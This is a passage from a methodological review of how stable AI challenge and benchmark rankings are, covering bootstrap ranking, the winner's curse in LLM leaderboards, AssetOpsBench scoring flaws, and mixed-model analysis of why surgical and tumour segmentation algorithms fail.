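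The winner of LNQ 2023 led the runner-up narrowly in median Dice (0.712 against 0.700) but more clearly in the average distance between its outlines and the reference (2.95 mm against 4.15 mm). The ranking counted both metrics. How secure a lead is depends on how consistently it appears from case to case, which a table of medians cannot show. The small number of submissions also helped keep the ranking stable, because rankings tend to become less stable as submissions increase.

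Larger test sets should also make the order more stable. In *Touchstone Benchmark*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2024) asked inventors to train their own algorithms to outline nine abdominal structures, then tested 19 algorithms on 5,160 CT scans from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and 743 from a hospital in Basel. The order was much more stable on the Baltimore scans than on smaller test sets. For any one structure, at most four algorithms were statistically tied for first place on the Baltimore scans, compared with up to eight on the Basel scans.

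The two collections also differ in their patients, scanners and annotations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But the difference is in the direction that statistical theory predicts. Random error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so seven times as many scans should reduce it by a factor of about 2.6.

However, a large test set from one place cannot show which algorithm is best elsewhere. MedNeXt and MedFormer had the best average results in Baltimore, while STU-Net and ResEncL did in Basel. One algorithm's Dice score for the kidneys differed by more than 0.80 between the two collections. Thousands more scans from Baltimore would make the Baltimore ranking more stable, but they would not show which algorithm is best in other places.

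### How often a small lead is luck

Researchers who publish a new method usually compare it with older ones in a table much like a challenge's. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 such papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, 126 on classification (assigning a label to an image) and 221 on segmentation. More than 80% highlighted the top method in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether its lead was statistically significant. The typical lead over the second-best method was 0.01 in accuracy or Dice. The median test set held 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

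For each paper with enough information, researchers estimated the probability that the top method was in fact no better than the runner-up, given the reported results. This Bayesian estimate gives readers the probability they generally want, whereas a p-value is calculated by assuming that the top method is no better.

How far the order of two methods can be trusted depends on how similarly they behave, which Christodoulou and colleagues call model congruence. Suppose two segmentation methods differ by 0.01 in mean Dice on 62 scans, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the probability that the higher-scoring method is actually no better is about 30%. If the correlation is 0.9, both methods tend to score poorly on the same scans, so the difference between their scores varies less from scan to scan, and the probability falls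 to about 12%. With a correlation of 0.5 and ten times as many scans, it would be about 5%.

Papers rarely report congruence, so the researchers estimated typical values from other data sets. They found a probability above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. They calculate that a classification study would need at least eight times the median number of test images to support a lead of 0.01, and a segmentation study ten times.

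A classification paper counts towards the 86% even if its claim has only a 10% probability of being false, so the figure is not the share of papers that are wrong. The borrowed congruence values are a weakness when judging any single paper, but the overall conclusion held with higher and lower values. Segmentation papers did better despite their smaller test sets because a Dice value summarises thousands of voxels, while a classified image is only right or wrong.

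### Why the winning score is usually too high

A submission's score reflects both its quality and its luck with the test cases. The highest score in a crowded field is likely to have benefited from luck, so it tends to overstate how well the winner would do on new cases. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect in rankings of language models. Its simplest example compares two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. In 3,000 simulated tests, the winner scored 51.5% on average, but its true success rate averaged 50.3%. The worse model won 43.4% of the time.

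The bootstrap estimates this excess poorly when submissions are nearly tied. Two equally good systems would each win half the time on new test sets, but on any one test set, one of them could easily lead by one standard error through luck. The bootstrap redraws cases from that same test set, so its redraws preserve the lead on average, and the lucky system comes first in about 84% of them. Adding more test cases doesn't solve the problem, because the accidental lead and the random variation between redraws shrink at the same rate.

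Xu and colleagues' remedy is to draw fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. Smaller samples vary more, so a slight accidental lead counts for less. With N tasks in total and m tasks in each redraw, they estimate the winner's excess as

$$\hat{b} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \times \text{average of}\;\big(\text{winner's score in the redraw} - \text{its score on all } N \text{ tasks}\big)$$

where the winner is whichever system comes first in that redraw. The square root scales the result back down, since luck plays a larger part in a small sample than in the full benchmark. By default m is N to the power 0.9, which makes 268 tasks out of 500.

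The remedy only partly works at this size. The lucky system in the example above would still come first in about 77% of redraws with 268 tasks and about 61% with 41. Using very few tasks also hides real differences. When Xu and colleagues simulated two models with a true gap of ten percentage points, the better one came first in 96.9% of redraws with the default size but only 80.8% with 41 tasks. The correction can also overshoot when the winner is well ahead and its score needs no adjustment.

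Even so, the method did well in tests. Xu and colleagues split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, picked a winner on one half and checked its score on the other. The winner's score was too high by 2.38 percentage points on average before the correction and off by 0.73 points after it. In further simulations, they compared the ordinary bootstrap with the best choice of m. The ordinary bootstrap was clearly worse when all models were equally good, only 4% to 13% less accurate when they were close, and about as good when they were far apart. Organisers who have used the ordinary version need not discard their results, but they should be careful with first places that look moderately secure.

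For example, in a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, two of the 173 entries shared first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck accounted for 0.9 points of that score. Each leader came first in about 30% of redraws and the third-placed system in 26%, and the benchmark could not separate the 13 systems in the leading group. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Halving the estimated contribution of luck to the winning score would take about four times as many tasks.

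### The AssetOpsBench challenge

Nearly all of these problems appeared in a 2025 challenge on industrial maintenance, described in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026). Teams built AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and uses tools to carry it out. The agents answered requests about equipment such as chillers, for example to list the faults that a certain sensor can detect. Of 149 registered teams, 24 produced a valid score, and the 11 that did so in both parts received a final rank.

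The design was unusually good for finding out what makes an agent work, because differences within a track had fewer possible causes than in an ordinary challenge. In the planning track, teams could change only the instructions for making a plan, not the code that carries it out. In the execution track, they could change only how the agent carried out its steps, not the planning instructions. Every team used the same language model, Llama 3 70B.

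The scoring was much weaker. Each track had 11 public scenarios and 11 hidden ones for the final evaluation. During the contest, teams could see their scores on the public scenarios but not the questions. An agent either completed a scenario or didn't, so each was worth about 9 points out of 100. Four teams tied at the top of the public planning table with 72.73, or 8 scenarios out of 11. Agents almost never completed the other three. In the final evaluation, every agent failed the same four hidden scenarios, so only the other seven could affect the order.

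Public scores in the execution track did not predict hidden ones. Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.13 across the 13 submissions. The public leader's score fell from 72.73 to 45.45, while two teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64. With so few submissions, a 95% interval for rho runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. A moderate positive relationship therefore remains possible, and Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the public scores carried no signal is too strong. In the planning track, which had 20 submissions, rho was 0.69.

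The organisers combined the scores in each track as

$$C = 0.6\,S_{\text{public}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{hidden}} + 0.1\,t$$

where t measured similarity of meaning. The final score was 40% planning and 60% execution. The two S scores ran from 0 to 100, but t ran from 0 to 1, so a component meant to count for 10% added at most 0.05 points. Smart Maintenance Crew won with 57.002 against 56.775 for WaterLevel. Putting t on the right scale would have reversed their order, as would weighting the two tracks equally. Third and fourth place were 0.001 points apart.

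Patel and colleagues then recalculated the ranking under 80 combinations of track weights and scales for t. The official winner came first in 44% of them, and the average tau between these rankings and the official one was 0.61. The 44% depends on which combinations they tried, and some were extreme enough to ignore a whole track. The reversals under equal weights and under the corrected scale are more worrying, because either rule would have been a reasonable choice.

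The public scores also counted twice as much as the hidden ones. On the hidden scenarios, Smart Maintenance Crew completed five out of 11 in each track and WaterLevel six. BlueCube, in fourth place overall, completed six in planning and seven in execution. These results show that the official winner owed its place to the public scenarios, on which teams had been able to test their agents repeatedly. They don't prove that BlueCube deserved to win, because a difference of one or two scenarios could easily be luck.

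Patel and colleagues also tried to explain what made agents succeed by grouping 331 code files from the submissions by similarity. They attribute the gains in the execution track to guardrail code, which catches faulty outputs and cleans them up or falls back on another answer, rather than to new agent designs. This explanation is plausible but tentative. They call the link an association because testing it would have required rerunning submissions with selected parts changed. Their four types of guardrail also cover 88% of the execution files, and code that nearly everyone used can hardly explain why some teams beat others. They also had only an incomplete archive of the code for the winning team's execution entry.

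### What a stable ranking leaves unexplained

Even when a ranking is secure, it doesn't show why some teams did better than others. In LNQ 2023, the winner kept first place in every bootstrap redraw. The top three teams had all trained on additional scans with complete outlines, and Dorent and colleagues see this as a reason for their success. But the fifth-placed team had also used such scans, and it did about as well as the fourth-placed team, which had not. The bootstrap results can't settle whether the extra scans helped, because the teams differed in many other ways and every redraw compares the same six finished systems.

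Bassi and colleagues, who had thousands of test scans, ran into this problem. Most of the best algorithms they tested were convolutional networks, an older type of image-processing network, built with the nnU-Net toolkit. They could not tell whether the networks themselves were better than the newer transformers or whether nnU-Net simply prepared the data and set up the training well. They concluded that trustworthy lessons about architecture were difficult to draw from the results and would require extensive ablation studies, which they did not have the resources to run for all 19 algorithms.

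## Which properties of the test images make algorithms fail?

Nearly every algorithm fails on some test images, and organisers can look for what those images have in common. Heller and colleagues did this for KiTS19 using five properties they already had on file, such as tumour size and slice thickness. But nobody routinely records many of the other properties that might matter, such as whether smoke clouds an image from a surgical camera or whether one instrument hides another.

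For such cases, Roß, Bruno and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond rankings*, the journal version of their 2021 preprint, propose four steps:

1. The organisers list the properties that might cause failure, drawing on published work, experts and a look at the worst results.
2. Someone labels the test images, or some of them, for each property.
3. A statistician fits a mixed model that relates the scores to the labels.
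4. Developers build a new algorithm aimed at the properties that do the most harm.

The usual alternative is to look through the worst images and judge by eye why the algorithms failed, as the organisers of ROBUST-MIS 2019 did with their 100 worst cases. Roß and colleagues consider this subjective and open to confirmation bias, since someone who expects smoke to cause trouble will tend to notice smoke. Comparing average scores for images with and without smoke is more objective, but if smoky images also tend to be dark, the difference in scores includes some of the effect of darkness. A regression that includes both properties can separate their effects, as long as enough images have one without the other.

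### The mixed model term by term

Ordinary regression is unsuitable because images from the same operation resemble each other. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) illustrates how much this grouping can matter. It ranked ten algorithms from ROBUST-MIS 2019 on 2,231 images from ten operations, and the order changed depending on whether the scores were combined over all images, by video or by phase of the operation. Mixed models are a standard way to handle such groups, but Roß and colleagues found them in only 1.7% of the 5,390 papers in MICCAI's proceedings from 2004 to 2021.

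For N scores, p properties and q groups, the linear mixed model is

$$y = \alpha\mathbf{1} + X\beta + Zu + \varepsilon$$

- y is the column of N scores, for example one Dice value per image.
- α is the intercept, the expected score of an image that has none of the properties. The **1** is a column of N ones, which gives every image this same starting point.
- X is a table with a row for each image and a column for each property. It contains a 1 where the image has the property and a 0 where it doesn't. β holds the p fixed effects, which are the amounts by which each property changes the score.
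- Z is a similar table for the groups, with a 1 in the column of the patient from whom the image came. u holds the q random effects, one shift for each group, which the model treats as draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) around zero.
- ε holds the residuals, the part of each score that the other terms leave unexplained. The model assumes that they too follow a normal distribution around zero.

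Suppose α is 0.85, the fixed effect of darkness is −0.10, and one patient's images tend to score 0.03 lower than expected from their properties. For a dark image from this patient, the model predicts 0.85 − 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.72. If the actual score is 0.74, the residual is 0.02.

The spread of the random effects shows how much of the variation left over by the fixed effects comes from differences between patients. If the variance between patients is 0.03 and the residual variance is 0.01, that share is 75%. Statisticians call it the intraclass correlation.

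An organiser who wants to know about five particular algorithms can give each a fixed effect in the model, while one who regards them as examples of a wider population can treat them as random effects. A simpler approximation is to average the scores over algorithms before fitting the model, as Heller and colleagues did.

### From Dice scores to odds

Dice scores fit this model badly. A completely missed instrument scores exactly 0, while a good outline scores just below the maximum of 1. The residuals therefore cluster instead of forming a bell curve. The usual remedy is the logit transformation, ln(y / (1 − y)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, but it did not make the residuals in ROBUST-MIS close enough to normal.

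Roß and colleagues therefore split the Dice coefficient into two parts. Recall is the share of an instrument's pixels that the algorithm marks, and precision is the share of the marked pixels that really belong to the instrument. They are related by

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Separating recall from precision also distinguishes the two submissions in the earlier example, which had the same Dice coefficient of 0.80 for the same tumour. The first had a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.90, and the second had the reverse.

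Each pixel is either right or wrong, which calls for a logistic model. For recall, let π be the probability that the algorithm marks a given pixel of the instrument. The model is

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \alpha\mathbf{1} + X\beta + Zu$$

The logarithm on the left is called the link function because it links a probability to the sum on the right, which can take any value. The model has no ε because the remaining randomness lies in whether each pixel is right or wrong. A second model of the same form describes precision.

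The fraction π / (1 − π) is the odds. A recall of 0.90 means odds of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, or nine pixels found for each one missed. Raising e to the power of a coefficient in β gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the corresponding image property multiplies the odds. If darkness has an odds ratio of 0.5, it lowers the odds from 9 to 4.5, and recall falls to 4.5 / 5.5, or about 0.82. Two properties that each halve the odds would together lower them to 2.25 and recall to about 0.69.

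The same odds ratio can mean different drops in recall. Halving the odds lowers recall by 0.08 when it starts at 0.90 and by 0.17 when it starts at 0.50. To tell how many more pixels an algorithm misses, a reader therefore needs both the odds ratio and the algorithm's recall on an ordinary image.

*Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence* reports an ordinary logistic regression in which the odds that the system detected a lesion rose by a factor of 5.5 for each tenfold increase in the lesion's volume (95% interval 4.4 to 7.0). If the system has an even chance of finding one lesion, it therefore has about an 85% chance of finding another ten times as large.

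### Harmful and harmless properties in ROBUST-MIS 2019

Teams in ROBUST-MIS 2019 had to outline each surgical instrument separately in images from a camera inside the patient's abdomen. The organisers drew more than 10,000 images from 30 operations of three types, as the design document in *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019* explains. They reserved one type of operation for the last and hardest stage of testing. Roß and colleagues analysed this stage, whose 2,728 images came from ten patients and showed 3,302 instruments. They used the results of five algorithms and left out a sixth because its training had broken the rules.

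They settled on twelve possible causes of failure, including blood, smoke, motion and poor lighting. Some can affect an instrument, the background or the whole image, so the model had 17 fixed effects: nine for the instrument, five for the background and three for the image. The algorithm, patient, image and instrument were random effects. A trained engineer answered eight questions about every image and nine about every instrument, producing 51,542 labels.

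Roß and colleagues fitted the models separately to the 1,184 images with one instrument and the 1,031 with several, because one instrument can cover another only when an image has several. They analysed recall and precision for each group, which made four analyses. The table gives the range of each significant odds ratio, where values below 1 mean worse performance. A dash means no significant effect.

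| Property | Recall, one instrument | Recall, several | Precision, one instrument | Precision, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument too dark | below 0.50 | 0.50–0.75 | 0.50–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
| Another instrument in front | not applicable | 0.50–0.75 | not applicable | below 0.50 |
| Other material in front of the instrument | 0.50–0.75 | – | 0.50–0.75 | – |
| Instrument in motion | – | 0.75–1 | 0.50–0.75 | – |
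| Other objects in the background | – | – | 0.50–0.75 | – |
| Smoke in the background | – | 0.75–1 | 0.75–1 | – |
| Whole image too dark | – | 0.75–1 | – | – |
| Tissue in front of the instrument | 1.25–1.50 | 1–1.25 | – | 1.25–1.50 |
| Reflections on the instrument | – | – | 1.25–1.50 | – |
| Instrument too bright | – | – | – | 1.25–1.50 |

The other seven properties had no significant effect in any analysis: smoke over the instrument, blood over the instrument, motion, blood in the background, reflections in the background, a dirty lens, and an image that was too bright overall.

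Blood and reflections seemed harmless, which was surprising because earlier work on surgical images had treated them as obstacles. Roß and colleagues list background smoke among the major sources of failure, but later write that they found no harmful effect of smoke. Their estimates support a small effect of background smoke in two of the four analyses, but do not support an effect of smoke over the instrument. Some of the seven properties without a significant effect may still be harmful. The effect of a dirty lens, for example, could go undetected if very few images were taken through one.

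Some of the entries in the table are probably due to chance. The four analyses estimated 66 effects with a significance threshold of 5%, so about three would look significant even if no property mattered. In fact 19 did, so most are probably real, but an effect that appears in only one analysis, such as that of reflections, deserves little confidence. Darkness on the instrument harmed performance in all four analyses, and a second instrument in front harmed it in both analyses that could include it.

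To see whether the labelling was worthwhile, Roß and colleagues asked five experts to rate how much each property had contributed to poor results in 100 images. The experts disagreed widely, and their ratings differed from the model's estimates. These differences are a good reason not to rely on one expert's impression, but they don't show that the model was right, because the experts had no images with good results for comparison.

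### How much evidence is in a pixel?

The logistic model treats the pixels of an instrument as independent trials after accounting for the random effects. But errors are clustered, because an algorithm that misses the tip of an instrument misses thousands of neighbouring pixels at once. If the pixels were independent, an algorithm expected to find 90% of an instrument's 20,000 pixels would have a measured recall that typically differed from 0.90 by only about 0.002. In practice, an algorithm can easily miss half of one instrument and find nearly all of the next.

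The random effect for each instrument accounts for much of this, since it lets an instrument be harder for all five algorithms. But the model has no term for a particular algorithm losing a particular instrument. Adding a random effect for each combination of algorithm and instrument would supply one, and would probably widen the confidence intervals somewhat.

When an algorithm marks nothing, its precision is undefined (0 divided by 0). The precision model therefore leaves out completely missed instruments, which are the worst failures and show up only in recall.

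The model also gives each property a single odds ratio for all algorithms, which would be misleading if darkness greatly worsened the performance of two algorithms and hardly affected the other three. The data cover only five algorithms and ten patients, all of whom had the same type of operation, so they are weak evidence about algorithms or surgery in general.

### An algorithm built from the findings

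Roß and colleagues reasoned that an algorithm could overcome several of the harmful properties by using the preceding seconds of video. A blurred or dark instrument may have been clear a moment earlier, and the people who drew the reference outlines had sometimes needed earlier images too.

They started from Mask R-CNN, a common network that draws a box around each object and then outlines the object inside it. When two instruments cross, a box often contains parts of both, which may explain why crossing instruments reduced performance so much. They added two inputs to the image. The first was optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves from one image to the next. The second was an instrument likelihood, another network's estimate of the probability that each pixel belongs to an instrument of any kind. A final processing step separated overlapping instruments.

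An ablation study measured what each part contributed, using a version of the Dice coefficient for several instruments:

| Input to the network | Mean | Median | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Image and motion | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Image and instrument likelihood | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Motion and instrument likelihood | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
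| All three, with the final step | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.32 |

The finished algorithm had the highest median score in the last stage of the challenge. Roß and colleagues also compared it with the four best earlier methods on seven groups of images, each with a different harmful property, and it did better in most groups.

These are good results, but they are only weak evidence that the failure analysis produced them. The analysis had pointed towards motion. Motion raised the mean by 0.23 when the network otherwise had only the image, but by 0.01 when it already had the instrument likelihood. The likelihood helped most, and it doesn't target any particular harmful property. The final step, which does target one of them, overlapping instruments, raised the mean by 0.01 and made the scores more consistent, but crossing instruments remained difficult. To test the effect of the failure analysis directly,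 researchers could give two groups of developers the same data and time, and show the analysis to only one group.

The comparison with earlier methods also reuses the test data, because Roß and colleagues learned the weaknesses from the last test stage and then scored their own algorithm on it. They did not use the test images to tune any settings, but they acknowledge that access to the other teams' results could be a competitive advantage. Any advantage in the overall score is probably modest, since darkness and motion are likely to cause trouble in any operation.

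The bias in favour of the new algorithm may be larger for the seven groups of images. The researchers chose those groups because the earlier algorithms had done badly on them, and some of that bad performance will have been bad luck with these particular images. A new algorithm would therefore tend to look better on them even if it were no better in general. The researchers could have avoided this by identifying the weaknesses from five of the patients' images and scoring the algorithm on the other five, or by using the two easier test stages for the analysis and saving the last one for the comparison.

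### Earlier studies of face recognition

In 2005, a group around Ross Beveridge and Geof Givens at Colorado State University and Jonathon Phillips at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began using mixed models to identify systematically why face-recognition algorithms fail. Roß and colleagues write that they knew of no earlier systematic work on the sources of algorithm failure, and in medical imaging there may well have been none.

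Face verification data suit mixed models. In a verification test, a system decides whether two photographs show the same person, so each outcome is either right or wrong. The same people appear repeatedly, which makes them natural random effects. In *Repeated Measures GLMM Estimation of Subject-Related and False Positive Threshold Effects*, Givens and colleagues (2005) repeated such a test at seven false-alarm rates, from one in 10,000 comparisons to one in 100. Gender, age, the eyes and a fringe over the forehead all significantly affected whether the system recognised someone. In *Linear and Generalized Linear Models for Analyzing Face Recognition Performance*, Beveridge, Givens and colleagues (2006) compared linear, logistic and mixed models on photographs of 1,072 people, with up to 11 factors including glasses, facial hair and make-up.

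The closest precedent is an analysis of the Face Recognition Grand Challenge. The researchers selected 351 people and three algorithms and, after removing a few faulty records, had 134,760 outcomes. Colorado State University's *Face Recognition Grand Challenge Study* made the whole table of outcomes public, in the format the statisticians used.

In *Factors that Influence Algorithm Performance*, Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues (2009) concluded from these data that properties of the people and photographs changed the success rate by more than the difference between the two best algorithms. They also found that almost no property affected all three algorithms in the same way and to the same degree. If this second finding also holds for surgical images, a single odds ratio for five algorithms hides considerable differences between them. Statisticians can check by adding interactions, which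 are extra terms that let a property affect each algorithm differently.

The group continued with *FRVT 2006* (Beveridge, Givens and colleagues, 2010), a study of three of the better algorithms in a US government test of commercial systems. In the group's later work on video, *It's About the Face Impostor Distribution*, Phillips, Givens and colleagues examined why three algorithms mistook one person for another in 1,401 videos of 265 people.

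Researchers had already used mixed models to analyse a challenge before 2021. Roß and colleagues extended this analysis to segmentation, where an outcome is an outline rather than a yes or no, and tried to build an algorithm from the results.

### When a property stands in for something else

The face-recognition work also shows that a strong statistical effect can be hard to act on. In the 2006 government test, systems failed more often on photographs with high edge density, meaning many sharp changes in brightness across the face. This finding was difficult to use because nobody can instruct a photographer to reduce edge density.

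Beveridge, Bolme and colleagues first suspected that edge density reflected focus, since a sharp photograph has more edges than a blurred one. But they noticed that the images with the highest edge density were always outdoor shots with harsh light and strong shadows. In *Quantifying How Lighting and Focus Affect Face Recognition Performance*, they therefore built a measure of how far the light came from the side, and a better measure of focus. They then compared four models: a baseline, and the baseline with lighting, with edge density, and with both.

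The model with both lighting and edge density predicted failures no better than the one with lighting alone. Once lighting was included, the effects of edge density and focus essentially vanished. The estimated probability of recognising someone was about 0.95 in frontal light and 0.65 in the strongest side light, an odds ratio of about 0.1. Edge density had predicted failure only because harsh light creates edges. A mixed model does not prevent such confounding when the real cause is missing from its factors.

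In the ROBUST-MIS results, algorithms seemed to do better when tissue lay in front of an instrument, but the tissue itself is unlikely to be the cause. Roß and colleagues suggest that tissue mostly lies over an instrument when the instrument is clearly visible and easy to tell from its surroundings. The tissue label would then partly indicate a clear view, and covering instruments with tissue would not help the algorithms.

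Researchers can test whether an image property makes an algorithm fail by changing that property and leaving the rest of the image alone. *SAM 2 in Robotic Surgery* (2024) tested SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, on surgical images with 18 kinds of artificial damage at several levels of severity. In one series of tests, the score for telling instruments from background was 89.4 out of 100 on the original images. The mildest motion blur lowered it to 83.0, and the mildest brightening only to 87.4. Because the images were otherwise identical, the damage must have caused the lower scores.

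Those results are consistent with the ROBUST-MIS finding that motion reduces performance while brightness has little effect. But they come from a different model, and artificial blur may look slightly different from the blur of a moving instrument.

Smoke can be tested in the opposite way, by removing it with software. *SurgiATM* (2025) describes an addition to existing smoke-removal methods. Applied to smoky surgical images before segmentation, it moderately improved the outlines of instruments. Smoke therefore probably harms segmentation somewhat, at least for the model in that experiment, and the small effect in the ROBUST-MIS table is more believable than the statement that smoke had no effect.

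### Patients and algorithms in recent tumour studies

Two studies from 2026 used mixed models to compare the effects of the patient and the algorithm on performance. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 publicly available brain tumour models, all from the BraTS challenges of 2018 to 2023, on scans of 648 patients. The analysis included a random effect for each patient and each tumour model. Differences between patients accounted for 31% to 72% of the variance and differences between tumour models for 4% to 22%, depending on the metric and the part of the tumour.

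A ranking table compares the models, which account for less of the variation in performance than the images do. This comparison slightly understates the models' effect, because successful challenge entries are more alike than randomly chosen algorithms would be. Even so, a hospital predicting how well a system will do on its next patient would learn more from the patient's scan than from the system's rank.

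The six recorded factors, which included age, sex and diagnosis, explained only 2% to 28% of the variance, so most of the difference in difficulty between patients came from factors that nobody had recorded.

One of the stronger effects was that models did worse on patients who had only a biopsy than on those whose surgeons removed the whole visible tumour, by 0.33 to 0.77 standard deviations in Dice. The larger collection consists of scans taken before surgery, so the operation can't have caused the errors. The type of surgery is another property that stands in for something else, since surgeons tend to choose a biopsy when a tumour is deep or has no clear border, and such tumours are probably also hard to outline.

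In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) trained three networks of very different design on the same 103 patients with liver cancer and tested them on 133 patients from two other collections. All three networks failed on the same patients. They missed small tumours in roughly two of three cases but outlined large ones reliably. After fitting a mixed model that accounted for tumour brightness, number of lesions, slice thickness and network design, the researchers concluded that tumour size mattered more than design.

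This agrees with what Heller and colleagues found for kidney tumours, but it doesn't show why small tumours are hard. The training scans contained almost no small tumours, while a third of the test scans contained them. Small tumours may be hard because they contain few voxels, or because the networks were trained on too few of them. Training the same networks on more small tumours would help to separate the two explanations, and a developer needs to know which is right before deciding whether to collect more scans.

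### The cost of labels and how to reduce it

The main practical obstacle to this kind of analysis is labelling the images. At five seconds per label, the 51,542 labels for the last stage of ROBUST-MIS would take about 72 hours. The training images and the other test stages brought the total to 195,148 labels. One engineer did the labelling, so nobody knows how often a second person would have given different answers. This matters because random errors in the labels usually make a property look less harmful than it is.

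Organisers can save effort by labelling only some of the test images, provided they choose the images at random. Roß and colleagues also suggest crowdsourcing with quality checks, or automatic labelling.

In radiology, much of the information is already recorded, because scanners store their settings with each image. *Clinical utility of foundation models in musculoskeletal MRI for biomarker fidelity* (2025) used such records to fit a mixed model of segmentation quality, with slice thickness, pixel spacing and several other settings as fixed effects. No one had to label images by hand, although the researchers had to estimate some missing values. They don't claim to have found causes. The image collections differed in body part as well as settings, and a random effect for each collection reduces this confounding but doesn't remove it.

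Organisers can also compute properties from the reference outlines. *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026* (2026) calculated properties such as each tumour's volume and number of separate pieces, and looked for features of the worst tenth of 1,343 cases. The study corrected for multiple testing and repeated the analysis with the worst 5% and 20%. It still calls its results exploratory, because the same cases were used to form the hypotheses and to produce the estimates. The ROBUST-MIS analysis is also exploratory to the extent that its list of properties came from looking at the challenge's own failures.

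Smoke, blood and blur don't appear in scanner records or outlines, but software may soon be able to label them. *SurgVisAgent* (2025) describes a system that recognises low light, over-exposure, motion blur and smoke in surgical images so that it can choose the right correction. Its developers made the blurred images artificially from clear ones, so organisers who want to use such a system should first compare its labels with a person's on a few hundred real images.

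## Which design choices and team habits go with a high rank?

Developers choose how to design their system and how to spend the weeks before the deadline. To learn which of these choices go with a high rank, researchers need to know what both the winning and the losing teams did. Eisenmann and colleagues collected this information for biomedical imaging in 2021. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly challenge on training small language models, did the same for their own participants in 2024.

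### How winners differed from other teams

The organisers of all 80 competitions at the two imaging conferences agreed to cooperate, so the researchers could link each team's questionnaire answers to its final rank. The online questionnaire had up to 168 questions about the team, its equipment, its working hours and its algorithm. Teams had to answer before they knew their rank, which reduced the risk that winners would remember their decisions as wiser than they were.

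The first conference, with 30 of the competitions, served partly as a trial run for the questionnaire. The researchers kept 249 of the 292 completed forms, all from lead developers using the version revised for the second conference, with only one form per team. In challenges where the researchers could contact teams directly, the median response rate was 72% (range 11% to 100%). In the others, the organisers passed on the link, so nobody knows what share of teams replied.

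The median respondent's team spent 80 working hours on developing its method. Almost all respondents (94%) used deep learning, and half submitted a single model rather than an ensemble. The winners differed from the others in several ways:

| | Winners | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Determined to win the challenge | 64% | 40% |
| Felt they had enough time for development | 86% | 66% |
| Hours of work before deciding to submit | 120 | 56 |
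| Share of development time spent analysing failures | 10% | 5% |
| Most common highest degree of the lead developer | doctorate (41%) | master's (47%) |

Winners also used ensembles of different kinds of models 2.5 times as often as other teams, and ensembles of copies of one model trained from different random starting points 5.6 times as often.

The forms included only 22 winners, so these results may not show what it takes to win. If all 22 answered the question about determination, 64% means 14 teams. If five of those 14 had answered differently, the winners would have appeared no more determined than the other respondents.

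### Eight factors that did not survive correction

Eisenmann and colleagues first tested each factor separately, using a logistic mixed model with the challenge as the random effect. Eight factors had a p-value below 0.05:

- the number of developers or engineers in the team
- the time invested before planning to submit
- the time spent on preparing and augmenting the data
- the use of a professionally managed cluster of graphics processors, the hardware on which teams train networks
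- the approach to developing the method
- the type of network architecture
- whether the team considered the challenge's metrics when it searched for good settings
- the augmentations it used

The researchers extracted more than 100 parameters from the forms, and 100 tests at this threshold would produce about five false positives. None of the eight factors remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing. Eight is a little more than chance would produce, so some of these factors may well matter, but the analysis can't show which.

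At least three of the eight factors also reflect a team's resources. A well-funded group is likely to have more engineers, more hours and a better cluster, so when each factor is tested alone, its estimated effect includes part of the others' effects. The researchers therefore also fitted two models, each with several factors chosen by experts in image analysis. These models let the effects of three factors vary between challenges: total training time, time spent studying the data and annotations, and time spent analysing failures. For example, an extra hundred hours of training might help a lot in one challenge and hardly at all in another.

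In the model that compared winners with all other teams, only determination to win had a p-value below 0.05. In the model that compared the top 30% of teams with the rest, only attention to the metrics did. Both results are weak evidence because each model tested several factors and neither result appeared in both models, even though a habit that helps a team win should usually also help it reach the top 30%.

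Determination may be a result of good performance rather than a cause of it. A team that badly wants to win may work harder, but a team whose system already does well on its own validation data has good reason to aim for first place. Asking teams before the final ranking keeps the result from influencing their answers, but by then most teams must have had some idea how good their system was.

Attention to the metrics is more likely to be a real cause of a high rank, because it can raise a score directly. Suppose a network assigns a tumour probability of 100% to 300 voxels and 40% to another 1,000. If those probabilities are right, 400 of the 1,000 are tumour, so the tumour has 700 voxels in total. A team that marks only the 300 voxels mislabels 400 and gets a Dice coefficient of 2 × 300 / (300 + 700) = 0.60. If it marks all 1,300, it mislabels 600, but its Dice coefficient rises to 2 × 700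 / (1,300 + 700) = 0.70.

A team that knows it will be judged by Dice can therefore gain 0.10 by changing one threshold, without improving its network. This may not help patients, since the higher-scoring outline contains more mistakes. Eisenmann and colleagues share this concern and interpret the importance of metrics as a sign that teams are fitting their systems to the score rather than solving the medical problem.

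### What 38 winners reported afterwards

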